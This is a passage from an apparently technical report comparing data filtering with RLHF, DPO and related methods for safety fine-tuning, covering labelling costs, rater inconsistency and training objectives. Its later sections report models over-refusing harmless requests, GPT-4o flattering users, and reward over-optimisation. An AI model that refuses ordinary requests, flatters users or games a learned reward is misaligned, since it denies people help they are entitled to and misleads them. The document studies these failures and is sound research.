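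The cheapest plans have weaknesses that the table doesn't show. A random sample of 500 examples would include only about 15 harmful ones for setting the filter's threshold. RLHF may also need several rounds of preference data, and three rounds of 10,000 human-labeled pairs would cost $30,000. The harm labels could be reused for the next model.

Time can be as much of a limit as money. Judging 100,000 samples at a minute each takes about 1,700 hours. Comparing 100,000 pairs of long answers at 419 seconds each takes about 11,600 hours, or nearly six years of full-time work for one person. Liu, Zeng and colleagues' team produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. At that rate, 100,000 labels would have taken 33 to 50 weeks, and the model would probably have changed several times by then.

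### How AI feedback changes the comparison

If people make the preference labels and a model makes the harm labels, 100,000 preference pairs cost about 1,000 times as much as labelling the whole dataset for harm. If a model makes both, the preference pairs cost about ten times as much, a difference of roughly $900. If a model labels only 10,000 preference pairs, the two methods cost almost the same.

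AI feedback goes back to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. People write a list of principles, such as not encouraging violence. A model then receives two responses to a prompt, along with some of the principles, and chooses the response that follows those principles better. The rest of the training works as in ordinary RLHF.

Banerjee and colleagues also automated the writing of prompts and responses. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote conversations, each ending in two alternative responses. Qwen3-32B compared each pair 32 times, with the responses in random order, and the majority vote set the label. The set of about 105,000 chat pairs cost $1,068, of which $1,053 was for judging. A single vote per pair would have cut the judging cost to about $33 but made the labels less stable.

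The team then trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on either human or AI data, spending the same amount on each. For $1,000, a developer could buy 769 human examples or about 98,000 AI ones. The team scored each trained model by how often an LLM judge preferred its response to a reference response.

Most of the improvement from AI data came from the first few hundred dollars' worth, and adding more could make a model worse. Olmo 3's win rate on chat prompts fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget reached $1,000. Human data helped little at these budgets. With $13,000 of human data, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 did better on chat than their best AI-trained versions, but Olmo 3 did not. In summarization, human data never matched AI data. Llama's best win rate was 59% with human data and 72% with AI data.

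A small amount of human data could also make a model worse. Qwen 2.5 won 41% of summarization comparisons before training, 20% after training on 230 human examples and 52% after training on 10,000. A developer who can afford only a few hundred human examples may get a better model by not training on them.

These results don't isolate the value of the labels, because the human and AI datasets also contained different responses and the models first learned to imitate the chosen ones. Better responses could explain part of the AI data's advantage. The experiments measured helpfulness and summarization, so they don't show whether AI preferences are as good as human ones at teaching a model to refuse harmful requests. The Qwen experiment described earlier, which used a safety classifier as the reward, is more direct evidence that automatic feedback can teach refusal.

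*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports weaker results for AI labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues started with a reward model, added public preference pairs, and compared ways of removing bad ones. The average score on reward-model tests rose by 0.1 points when language models did the checking alone and by 2.3 when people did it. After eight rounds, filtering had reached 79.0 with human guidance, compared with 74.2 without it. They suggest that the language models they used as judges may have been too weak.

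The human labels were also unusually careful. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the reward model by 0.4 points, compared with 3.2 points when labellers also had written guidelines for each pair, search engines and AI assistants. A cheap human label made without this help may therefore offer little advantage over an AI label.

### What people still have to do

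With AI feedback, people still have to decide what counts as harmful or better, write those criteria down for the AI judge, and check its decisions. Lambert recommends that newcomers try AI feedback first, but expects larger projects to add human data eventually. Leading AI companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

AI labels also reduce how much disturbing text people have to read when they label harmful samples or compare answers to harmful prompts. Hakimi and colleagues warned their workers about the content and let them stop at any time, but they note that long exposure to hostile material can cause psychological harm.

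People still have to do some of this reading, because someone has to label the test data. In the hate-speech study, 4,350 of the roughly 8,150 human judgements were for the 1,200 comments that the team used to evaluate the classifiers. At five cents each, these 4,350 judgements cost about $220, nearly eight times as much as all of GPT-5.2's labels.

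## How far the labels can be trusted

Choi and colleagues object that preference labels are subjective as well as costly. "Subjective" covers at least four problems. A labeller can make a careless mistake, or have no settled opinion and answer only because the task requires it. Two careful labellers can hold different values, or share the same values but read a word such as "helpful" differently.

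Collecting more labels per item helps correct careless mistakes, because most labellers won't make the same one, but the developer still has to decide whose view counts when labellers disagree about values. Clearer instructions help when labellers interpret a word differently. When labellers have no opinion about an item, it may be best not to ask them for a label.

### Labellers who disagree with themselves

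Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers have worked hard on how to combine people's preferences but have done very little to check that the answers they collect are preferences at all. They searched two public datasets for people who had judged the same thing twice. In the first, PRISM, people score chatbots' responses on a 100-point scale. In the second, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100.

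In PRISM, they found 683 pairs of very similar exchanges that one person had scored twice. The two scores were at least 15 points apart in 136 pairs, or 20%. An appendix gives 55% for a much larger pool of pairs, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs are counted. Many of the 136 pairs also had different responses, which may deserve different scores. Only 44 had the same prompt, response and model. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these by hand:

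| Likely explanation | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| An opinion formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Carelessness or confusion | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| A real but unsettled view | 1 | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection, scored 63 and 85 |

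The sorting depended on the coder's judgement of whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about each exchange. Another coder might have attributed the scores for "Hello" to carelessness. Greetings and thanks made up 18 of the 44 cases and have little to do with safety.

The PluriHarms ratings are closer to the labels a filter needs. In each of three pairs, the two prompts asked for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version of it.

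For two of the three pairs, the group's average rating hardly changed with the wording, so the individual swings cancelled out. For the reactor prompts, the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7. More raters would not have removed that difference, because the wording shifted people's ratings in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that independent errors centred on the right answer average out as labels accumulate, while a persistent shift in one direction remains. They suspect that stressful working conditions could shift many labellers' judgements at once, but they have not yet tested this.

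Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistency changes the final labels. They measured how much each PluriHarms rater's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, compared with random sets of the same person's ratings. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average than the other half. They also simulated panels of five raters, counting a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. They report that removing the less consistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix, the label changed for 17 prompts when only consistent raters voted, and for 11 when only inconsistent raters voted.

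These figures are less damning than they look. The simulation has no control in which a random half of the raters votes, and some labels near the cutoff would probably flip whichever raters were left out. The measure of inconsistency is also debatable, because a theme includes both mild and serious prompts, and a rater who distinguishes between them can look less consistent than one who considers them all very harmful. Some of the 13-point gap may reflect strictness instead of reliability.

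Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better model. They also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. That should include many safety comparisons, such as one between a refusal and working instructions for a bomb. Labels on borderline requests and contested topics are harder to trust.

A developer can check labellers for inconsistency by showing them some items twice, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest. Repeating 5% of the items adds about 5% to the labelling budget. Screening people in advance is unlikely to work as well, since age, politics, education and other traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. But repeated items can't reveal differences in how people read the question, because someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look consistent.

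### How often labellers agree

Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_observed − p_chance) / (1 − p_chance)

In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of people judged whether a response broke a specific written rule. They agreed 88.9% of the time, with a κ of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. An LLM judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time (κ = 0.71).

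Agreement is lower on difficult cases. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) collected harm labels from people for prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong, and agreement between the labelers had a κ of 0.55. Training a classifier on these labels still gave a slightly higher average F1 than training it on the original labels for the same prompts (0.811 compared with 0.800).

For preference labels, *TaP* (2025) found that language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time on which of two responses was better, well above the rate for people. This agreement may overstate how reliable AI feedback is, because models trained on similar text can share a bias that a vote among them won't remove.

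### Giving reliable labellers more weight

Ordinary DPO treats a pair with a 3–2 vote exactly like one with a 5–0 vote. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, propose a method called RGPO that takes both the vote and the voters into account:

1. Assume that every comparison has a true answer: response A is better, response B is better, or they tie.
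2. Use the votes to estimate how probable each answer is.
3. For each labeller, estimate how often they give each answer when a particular answer is true.
4. Recalculate the probable answers with these estimates, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers settle.
5. Drop the probable ties and run DPO on the rest, with more weight on pairs where reliable labellers agree.

If all five labellers are equally reliable and the method's scaling coefficient is 1, a pair with a 5–0 vote gets a weight of about 0.88 and a pair with a 3–2 vote gets about 0.51. The 3–2 pair still has more than half the influence of the 5–0 pair, so dropping ties may matter more than the weights.

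On MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 labellers, RGPO classed 29% of comparisons as ties, compared with 12% when every vote counted equally. Llama 3 8B's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, rose from 43.7% with ordinary DPO to 46.6% with RGPO. RGPO without the weights still reached 45.4%, and dropping the comparisons that labellers felt least sure about gave 45.2%. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the win rate fell from 78.2% with DPO to 77.1% with RGPO. The labels were all about helpfulness, so the experiment doesn't show whether RGPO would make a model safer.

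The average labeller's estimated reliability on MultiPref was 0.646, where 1 is perfect and random guessing among the three answers would give 0.33. RGPO measures reliability against its own estimate of the truth, so if a minority of labellers consistently apply different values, it will tend to rate them as unreliable and reduce their influence.

### When more than one answer is right

Pluralists object to this treatment of disagreement. They argue that a split vote can show what different people want, and that averaging the votes discards this information. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the year of Malaysia's independence. Both 1957, when Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Malaysia was formed, are reasonable answers, but a method that rewards a single winner must favor one.

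In one study, 20 Malaysians marked responses as acceptable or unacceptable instead of choosing the best. Three people judged three responses to each of 107 prompts. For 79% of the prompts, at least two of the three people accepted more than one response.

Chua and colleagues found that about 80% of prompts had more than one majority-accepted response. This is weaker evidence for different cultural viewpoints than it first appears, because participants accepted 625 of 963 responses (65%), and accepting responses at random at that rate would have given almost exactly the same result. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, since some defended a losing response on coherent local or practical grounds.

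The result still shows a weakness of preference pairs. When both responses are acceptable, the labeler has to mark one as rejected. In a safety dataset, the rejected response might be a sensible refusal that was slightly less polite than the other one.

### "Harmful" is also a judgement

Filtering has these problems too, because someone has to decide what counts as harmful. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) of Cisco had GPT-5.4 label 392 conversations under several definitions, including those published by OpenAI and Meta. For hate speech, any two sets of labels differed on 3 to 20 conversations per 1,000. For non-violent crime, which ranges from copyright infringement to making drugs, they differed on 209 to 587 per 1,000. Two developers could therefore run the same filter on the same data with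 different definitions and delete very different samples.

Berlin and Swanda's remedy is a much longer definition with rulings on borderline cases. Their document on harassment has more than 300 lines. Three people who used the document on non-violent crime still disagreed on 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for three language models given the same text. Some of the human disagreement was only about whether a conversation belonged under non-violent crime or another category, such as financial harm, which wouldn't affect a filter that deletes all kinds of harmful samples.

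They also recommend separate labels for harmful intent and harmful content. If a user asks for a defamatory message about a coworker and the model refuses, the intent is harmful but the response isn't. Separate labels let a filter keep this refusal, which it might delete if the whole exchange had a single label.

An automatic filter applies its standard consistently, giving a sample the same score every time, but a score of 0.7 doesn't show whose standard that is. This can be hard to trace, as the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset shows. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) write in *PKU-SafeRLHF* that human annotators had been inconsistent in earlier work even after extensive training, so they had GPT-4 recommend and explain a label for each response. A team of 28 annotators made the decisions with this advice in front of them, and GPT-4 also carried out the first round of quality checks. A filter that uses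 this dataset as its reference set, as the one in *Follow the Gradient* does, therefore reflects a mix of the annotators' views, the project's guidelines and GPT-4's judgments.

### "Chosen" does not mean safe

A harm label records whether a response is harmful, while a preference label only records which of two responses is better. If both responses give instructions for a crime, the labeler correctly chooses the less dangerous one, so a developer would be wrong to assume that "chosen" means "safe".

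The full results of the GPT-4o-mini recheck by Kumar and colleagues show how often this matters:

| | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs checked | 43,452 | 49,388 | 92,840 |
| Chosen response unsafe | 82.2% | 6.6% | – |
| Rejected response safe | 2.1% | 87.2% | – |
| Safe chosen and unsafe rejected | 16.0% | 8.0% | 11.8% |

Only 10,931 pairs contrasted a safe chosen response with an unsafe rejected one. Most of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs compared two unsafe responses, while most of the HH-RLHF pairs compared two safe ones. In one HH-RLHF pair, a user asks for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address. The rejected response politely declines, and the chosen one is "Sure, what's your question?" Training on this pair would favour the more compliant response.

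The judge, GPT-4o-mini, makes mistakes too. Two of the paper's authors labelled 200 responses to harmful test prompts without seeing its verdicts, which matched theirs on 93%. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, the judge had labelled safe a response that they considered unsafe. It had labelled 100 of the 200 safe, so 13% of its "safe" verdicts were wrong. At the same rate, about 76% of HH-RLHF's rejected responses would be safe instead of 87.2%, and the main finding would still hold. But about 1,400 of the 10,931 chosen responses in the cleaned dataset would still be unsafe. The real number could be quite different, since the test responses came from other prompts and models.

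The PKU-SafeRLHF figures are also hard to reconcile with the dataset's own labels. The judge rated about 90% of the responses in these pairs unsafe, chosen and rejected combined, but Ji and colleagues' labels mark only about half of all responses in the dataset as unsafe. The 43,452 pairs may not be typical of the 166,800 that Ji and colleagues describe. That is more likely than the judge being too strict, because it tended to miss harm in the test.

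A developer could have prevented much of the confusion by using those existing labels to select suitable pairs, which requires no new judge. PKU-SafeRLHF also records separately which response is more helpful and which is less harmful. Ji and colleagues compared training on these two preferences with training on a single overall preference. For one of their models, evaluators favoured the trained version over the original for harmlessness in 94.0% of comparisons after training on separate preferences, and in 88.6% after training on a single one. The two runs used different training algorithms, so the difference may not be due to the labels alone.

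### What a wrong label does

Suppose a dataset has ten samples about breaking into a house, five with instructions and five with refusals. A filter mistakenly keeps one set of instructions and deletes one refusal. SFT then trains on four refusals and one set of instructions, and a model that imitated them perfectly would give instructions one time in five. The rate would be one in six if the filter had kept all five refusals, and zero if it had deleted all the instructions.

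**Keeping a harmful sample** is the more dangerous mistake because SFT treats it as a correct answer. The damage depends on its share of the answers to harmful requests, which can be much larger than its share of the dataset. This may be why 100 harmful samples did so much damage in the *GradShield* experiment, where the rest of the data was mostly dialogue summaries and included little to counter them.

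When a filter deletes a good sample by mistake, the model doesn't learn anything wrong, and losing a few rarely matters. These mistakes are more harmful when the filter keeps deleting the same kind of sample, such as medical questions or refusals.

**A preference reversed** pushes the model in the wrong direction twice, towards the instructions and away from the refusal. But other pairs can outvote it. If a developer has ten pairs about break-ins and one is reversed, a reward model will probably still learn to score refusals higher, and reinforcement learning will then favour refusing. Random slips have to be very common to change this. Suppose people prefer the refusal 90% of the time, and one label in five is flipped by accident. The refusal still wins

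0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

or 74% of the labels. The preference looks weaker than it is, but it points the right way.

Collecting more labels doesn't correct errors that labellers share. If the instructions tell labellers to reward helpfulness and most of them mark refusals down as unhelpful, the reward model will learn that complying is better, and more labels under the same instructions will only reinforce that preference. A filter can also fail systematically if its definition of harm leaves out a topic, because it will keep nearly every harmful sample on that topic, however consistently it scores them.

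## What training does with the data each method provides

Even with perfect labels, filtering and preference training would change a model in different ways, because the training that follows maximises different quantities.

### The objectives side by side

Training adjusts a model's weights to make some quantity, the objective, as large as possible. The four objectives below are written for one prompt and share these symbols:

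- π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives response y to the prompt.
- π₀(y) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the starting model.
- y⁺ and y⁻ are the chosen and rejected responses in a preference pair.
- r(y) is the reward model's score for response y.
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5.
- β is a positive number that sets how strongly training holds the model near its starting point.

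| Training | Quantity to maximise | Averaged over |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on kept samples | log π(y) | Samples the filter kept |
| Reward model | log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)) | Preference pairs |
| Last step of RLHF | r(y) − β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] | Responses the model writes during training |
| DPO | log σ(β log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)]) | Preference pairs |

Papers usually put a minus sign in front of these quantities and minimise them, and then call them losses.

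The filter doesn't appear in the SFT formula. It only decides which samples go into the average.

The reward model's objective comes from the Bradley–Terry model of choice, which assumes that a labeller prefers y⁺ to y⁻ with probability σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)). If a refusal scores 2 points more than a set of instructions, about 88% of labels should favour the refusal, because σ(2) ≈ 0.88. Liu, Shi and Sun note that only differences between scores affect these probabilities. Adding 10 points to every response to a prompt would leave them unchanged. A reward score alone therefore can't show that a response is safe, only that it is better than another response to the same prompt.

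In the RLHF objective, the average of log[π(y)/π₀(y)] over the model's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. It grows quickly if the model often writes things that the starting model would rarely have written. This step needs reinforcement learning because the responses change as the model changes, so the developer can't maximise the objective by ordinary gradient descent on stored text.

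DPO follows from the RLHF objective in three steps. First, the model that maximises the RLHF objective has a known form:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the DPO objective, which uses the model's own probabilities in place of a reward model.

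DPO also gives each pair a weight, which is largest when the model ranks the two responses in the wrong order. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, and the weight shrinks as the model learns the correct order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, the model could degenerate into meaningless text.

### Filtered fine-tuning as a limited form of reinforcement learning

SFT on filtered data is closely related to reinforcement learning. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) describes SFT as maximising a lower bound on a reinforcement learning objective, and *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) writes out the proof.

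Let the reward R(y) be 1 for a response that the filter keeps and 0 for one that it removes. Reinforcement learning would then maximise

J = Σ π(y) R(y)

which is the probability that the model writes a response the filter would keep. The sum runs over all possible responses. The lower bound takes four steps:

1. Let μ(y) be the probability of response y in the unfiltered data, and let u(y) = π(y)/μ(y). If the data could contain every response the model might write, then J = Σ μ(y) R(y) u(y).
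2. For any positive number u, u ≥ 1 + log u.
3. Therefore J ≥ Σ μ(y) R(y) [1 + log π(y) − log μ(y)].
4. Only log π(y) depends on the model. If c is the share of the data that the filter keeps, the right-hand side equals c times the average of log π(y) over the kept samples, plus a constant.

That average is the SFT objective, so each improvement in it raises a floor under J.

The lower bound can be far below J. The two sides of the inequality in step 2 are equal only at u = 1, when a response is as probable under the model as in the data. At u = 5, the right-hand side is 2.6, and at u = 0.1 it is −1.3. Zhu and colleagues note that the bound gets looser as the model moves away from the distribution of the data.

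Heavy filtering also loosens the bound. A model that imitated the kept samples perfectly would have J = 1, but the bound would be c(1 + log(1/c)). This is about 0.94 if the filter keeps two thirds of the data, roughly the share kept in SAFT's main test, and 0.33 if it keeps a tenth. If the filter removes every sample for some prompt, c and the bound are both 0 for that prompt whatever the model does, so SFT gives no assurance about the model's answer.

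Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by giving kept samples different weights. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses a version of their method for comparison. This version weights each sample by how much more probable it has become since the start of training and limits the weight to between 0.2 and 1.8. The weights are all positive, so this version still doesn't push the model away from anything.

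The same theory suggests why a few missed harmful samples can do so much damage. In reinforcement learning, a response the model writes 1% of the time gets an update only 1% of the time. *GFT* (2026) shows that SFT is equivalent to rewarding only an exact match with the stored response and multiplying the update by 1/π(y), where π(y) is the probability the model gives that response. For a response with a probability of 1%, the multiplier is 100, which cancels out its rarity. A safe model gives harmful answers a low probability, so SFT on a missed harmful sample pushes the model hard towards an answer it would almost never have written.

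Dynamic fine-tuning removes the multiplier, so improbable samples have less influence. This might make missed harmful samples less dangerous, but Zhu and colleagues tested it on maths, medicine and code, not on safety. It also discards useful information. Llama 2 7B averaged 31.4% on medical tests before training. After training on 10,000 medical questions, it averaged 33.4% with ordinary SFT and 29.2% with dynamic fine-tuning. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model raised the dynamic fine-tuning average to 42.0%.

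### What happens to one harmful prompt

Suppose a model refuses a harmful prompt with probability 0.6 and complies with probability 0.4. One sample in the dataset pairs this prompt with a response that complies, and no other sample contains the prompt.

SFT on the sample would make the model more likely to comply. If a filter deletes the sample, training makes no direct update on this prompt, and the model still complies about 40% of the time. The rest of the data may shift that rate by making the model more or less compliant in general, but none of the training is designed to lower it.

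RLHF can lower the probability that the model gives the harmful instructions. Suppose the reward model scores the refusal 2 points higher than the instructions and β is 1. According to the formula for π*, the best model multiplies the odds of refusing by e², or about 7.39. This raises the odds from 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 to about 11.1, which is a 0.92 probability of refusing.

Reinforcement learning would make refusals more likely here even without negative rewards. With a reward of 1 for refusing and 0 for complying, it would still reinforce refusals, because the model already writes them 60% of the time and would earn a reward for each. Filtered SFT uses the same rewards but only on stored responses, and the only stored response to this prompt was deleted. The developer could get a similar effect with filtered SFT by replacing that response with a refusal, since raising the probability of one response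 lowers that of the others.

The starting model also limits what RLHF can do. If the model had refused this prompt only 1% of the time, the same reward gap and β would have raised the rate to just 7%.

A gap of 2 points implies that about 88% of the labels favour the refusal, and if they do, DPO has the same optimum as RLHF. If all the labels favour the refusal, the DPO objective keeps rising as the gap between the two responses grows, so the developer has to stop training before the model moves too far. Lambert lists several DPO variants that address this kind of overfitting, for example by assuming that some of the labels are wrong.

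### When the reward is wrong

The refusal rate of 0.92 is an improvement only because the reward model was right about the prompt. Suppose the same reward model also scores responses to a harmless question about how to kill a Linux process, and mistakenly gives a refusal 1 point more than a helpful answer. The starting model refuses this question 5% of the time. The formula for π* gives these refusal rates:

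| β | Harmful prompt | Harmless question |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 5% |
| 2 | 80% | 8% |
| 1 | 92% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 28% |
| 0.25 | Almost 100% | 74% |

Lowering β from 1 to 0.25 improves the result on the harmful prompt by only about 8 points, but makes the model refuse the harmless question about six times as often.

As training continues, the reward keeps rising, but the quality the developer cares about improves and then gets worse. Lambert calls this over-optimisation. It differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An over-optimised model also earns a high reward on new prompts, but the reward is an imperfect measure of quality.

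Bai and colleagues demonstrated over-optimisation in 2022, in an experiment that Lambert describes. They split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one model for reinforcement learning and the other only for testing. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model no longer carried over to the second. A stronger KL penalty reduces the problem but can slow training. Lambert considers over-optimisation unavoidable in RLHF because a learned reward is always an approximation.

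A filter's mistakes have a more limited effect than a reward model's. With filtering, the model can only imitate the samples that the filter wrongly kept. In RLHF, it can produce new responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly, and training then makes those responses more common.

Training is known to make some models refuse harmless requests. Lambert gives the example of a chat model that declined to explain how to kill a Linux process, saying it would not help harm "any other living being". Such refusals were common in 2023, especially from Llama 2's chat models, and have become rarer since. Lambert argues that the developers' data guidelines and the system prompts, as well as the training method, influenced how often the models refused.

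The reward still matters a great deal. In the Qwen experiment described earlier, rewarding only safety made the model refuse almost everything. DPO can also leave a model refusing too much. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters had an over-refusal score of 0.692 after DPO, compared with 0.500 for a method that adjusts the model's activations instead. Fine-tuning the DPO model on harmless data then lowered its score to 0.324. With Llama 3.1 8B, however, DPO led to less over-refusal than Flow, another method trained on the same pairs, so the problem is not specific to DPO.

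Models can also fail in the opposite way, by flattering users. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o agree with almost anything. When a user claimed to be both a god and a prophet, it answered, "That's incredibly powerful." Lambert explains that preference data can reinforce such behaviour if it gives too much weight to supportiveness and too little to accuracy. A harm filter would probably not have caught this either, because flattering answers rarely look harmful.

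### How DPO can lower both probabilities

Another weakness of DPO is that its objective can improve while the chosen response becomes less likely, because it depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. Suppose a model refuses a prompt (the chosen response) with probability 0.6, gives instructions (the rejected response) with probability 0.3, and says something else with probability 0.1. Training might change these to 0.3, 0.03 and 0.67. The refusal is then half as likely as before, but the instructions are a tenth as likely, so the ratio rises from 2 to 10. With β = 1, σ rises from 0.5 to 0.83, which is a large improvement in the objective.

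Most of the probability has moved to "something else", which no label covers and which could be a better refusal, nonsense or a different harmful answer. Lambert calls this preference displacement and notes that its practical effect is not well understood. It may help explain why methods that sample new responses can do better than DPO. A common remedy is to add the SFT objective for the chosen response to keep that response's probability high.

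*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) found a similar benefit from combining SFT and DPO. It trained a small add-on to make a model behave like a safer version of itself. SFT on the safer version's answers kept the text fluent but improved safety only a little. DPO, with those answers as chosen and the original model's unsafe answers as rejected, made the model safer but its writing worse. SFT followed by DPO produced answers that were both fluent and safe. This comparison resembles the choice between filtered SFT and preference training, but the SFT data consisted of deliberately safe answers rather than examples left after filtering.

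DPO can also favor longer responses. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) notes this risk and DPO's sensitivity to wrong labels, and reports that practitioners typically use DPO with clean, high-quality data on models that are already aligned. A developer who chooses DPO to avoid filtering may therefore end up filtering the preference pairs.

### Keeping bad samples as negatives

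A developer with harm labels but no preference pairs can train on the bad samples instead of deleting them, by reversing the SFT objective so that each bad response becomes less likely.

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, explain why training a model to make stored bad responses less likely fails. As a response's probability π(y) approaches zero, −log π(y) grows without limit, so training can always gain more by lowering the probability further, which eventually wrecks the model. Stored responses are used on every pass through the data, however unlikely they have become. Reinforcement learning on responses newly sampled from the model avoids this problem because very unlikely responses are rarely sampled again.

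Deleting the bad samples solves the problem. Le Roux and colleagues describe this approach as stable and quick to learn from, but say it has an "opportunity cost". Their method, TOPR, trains on good samples exactly as SFT does, and multiplies the push away from each bad sample by π(y)/μ(y), capped at 1. If the compliant answer in our example had a probability of 0.4 when the data was collected and training has reduced it to 0.04, the push is a tenth of its full strength. Because the push weakens as the bad answer becomes less likely, it can't grow out of control.

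KTO, which also learns from single samples marked good or bad, limits the push in a different way. Let d(y) = log[π(y)/π₀(y)] be the change in a response's log probability since the start of training, and let z be an estimate of the model's overall KL divergence from its starting point. KTO maximises

- σ(β[d(y) − z]) for a good sample, and
- σ(β[z − d(y)]) for a bad one.

Each expression stays between 0 and 1. The developer can multiply the two by different weights if one kind of sample is much rarer. In the example, with β = 1 and z close to 0, the expression for the compliant answer starts at 0.5. By the time the answer's probability falls from 0.4 to 0.04, the expression is 0.91 and the push is about a third as strong as at the start.

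KTO and TOPR can train the model against responses labelled harmful, whereas filtering can only remove them. This makes labelling errors more damaging. If a good refusal is wrongly labelled harmful, KTO or TOPR would train the model against it instead of just leaving it out.

Conditional training uses bad text without pushing the model away from it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) split each document into sentences or lines, scored them automatically, and put a "good" or "bad" marker before each one. The model trained on everything with the ordinary SFT objective. To generate text, they started with the "good" marker, so the model continued with the kind of text that had followed it in training.

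For the prompt in our example, conditional training would teach the model that instructions come after the "bad" marker, but not what should come after the "good" one unless the data also included refusals of similar prompts. The harmful knowledge stays in the model, so the developer would have to prevent users from inserting the "bad" marker.

Developers who already have preference pairs can use harm labels to correct them. *BSO* (2026) describes SafeDPO, a method that reverses a pair whenever the chosen response is unsafe and the rejected one is safe. It also requires a wider gap between a safe and an unsafe response than between two responses that are equally safe. The reversal corrects pairs in which labellers preferred a helpful but dangerous answer, but when both responses are unsafe, one of them is still marked as preferred.

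### Direct comparisons

No published experiment, including the original tests of SAFT, appears to compare filtered SFT with RLHF or DPO on the same contaminated fine-tuning dataset. The nearest evidence comes from other tasks or from pretraining.

Le Roux and colleagues compared ways of training on correct and incorrect answers to maths problems. Using the incorrect answers as negative examples gave higher accuracy and made better use of the data than discarding them. DPO did better than the simple reversed objective but worse than TOPR. Maths answers are easy to mark right or wrong, so these results may overstate the benefit for safety data, where more labels would be wrong.

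The most systematic comparison is by Korbak and colleagues (2023). They trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on 3.3 billion tokens and tried to stop them from producing toxic language, personal information and badly formatted Python code. For each task, every method used the same rewards from an automatic scorer, which separates the effect of the training objective from the cost and quality of the labels.

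They compared ordinary pretraining with five methods:

- **Filtering** dropped documents whose average reward was below a threshold and repeated the others, so that the total amount of training stayed the same.
- **Conditional training** used the good and bad markers.
- **Unlikelihood training** lowered the probability of each token in the bad passages, with an objective that can't grow without limit.
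- **Reward-weighted regression** trained on everything but gave passages with a higher reward more weight.
- **Advantage-weighted regression** did the same after subtracting the reward that the model expected.

The last two are offline reinforcement learning methods, which learn from stored text instead of new responses. They give every passage a positive weight, so they work like a soft filter and never directly train the model against a bad passage.

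Conditional training gave the best overall balance of good behaviour and capability. It lowered the average toxicity score from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011. Filtering came first or second for good behaviour on all three tasks, and it beat conditional training on code formatting. However, on the personal information and code tasks, filtering left the model's output furthest from that of a much stronger model, which Korbak and colleagues treat as a loss of general capability. Filtering did better on a test of working code than this measure would suggest, and it was the only method to match ordinary pretraining when the model had 100 attempts at each problem.

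The two reinforcement learning methods improved behaviour only slightly and reduced capability considerably. Unlikelihood training was erratic, and under adversarial prompts it was the most robust method for toxicity but the least robust for personal information.

Korbak and colleagues also tried the five methods as fine-tuning, after ordinary pretraining on 50% or 90% of the data. None of the fine-tuned models did as well as a model pretrained with conditional training from the start. For personal information, the score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with conditional pretraining, 0.0018 after fine-tuning on about 1.6 billion tokens and 0.0023 after fine-tuning on about 300 million. When attacked with increasingly effective prompts, the pretrained model took ten rounds to become as bad as a fine-tuned model was after one.

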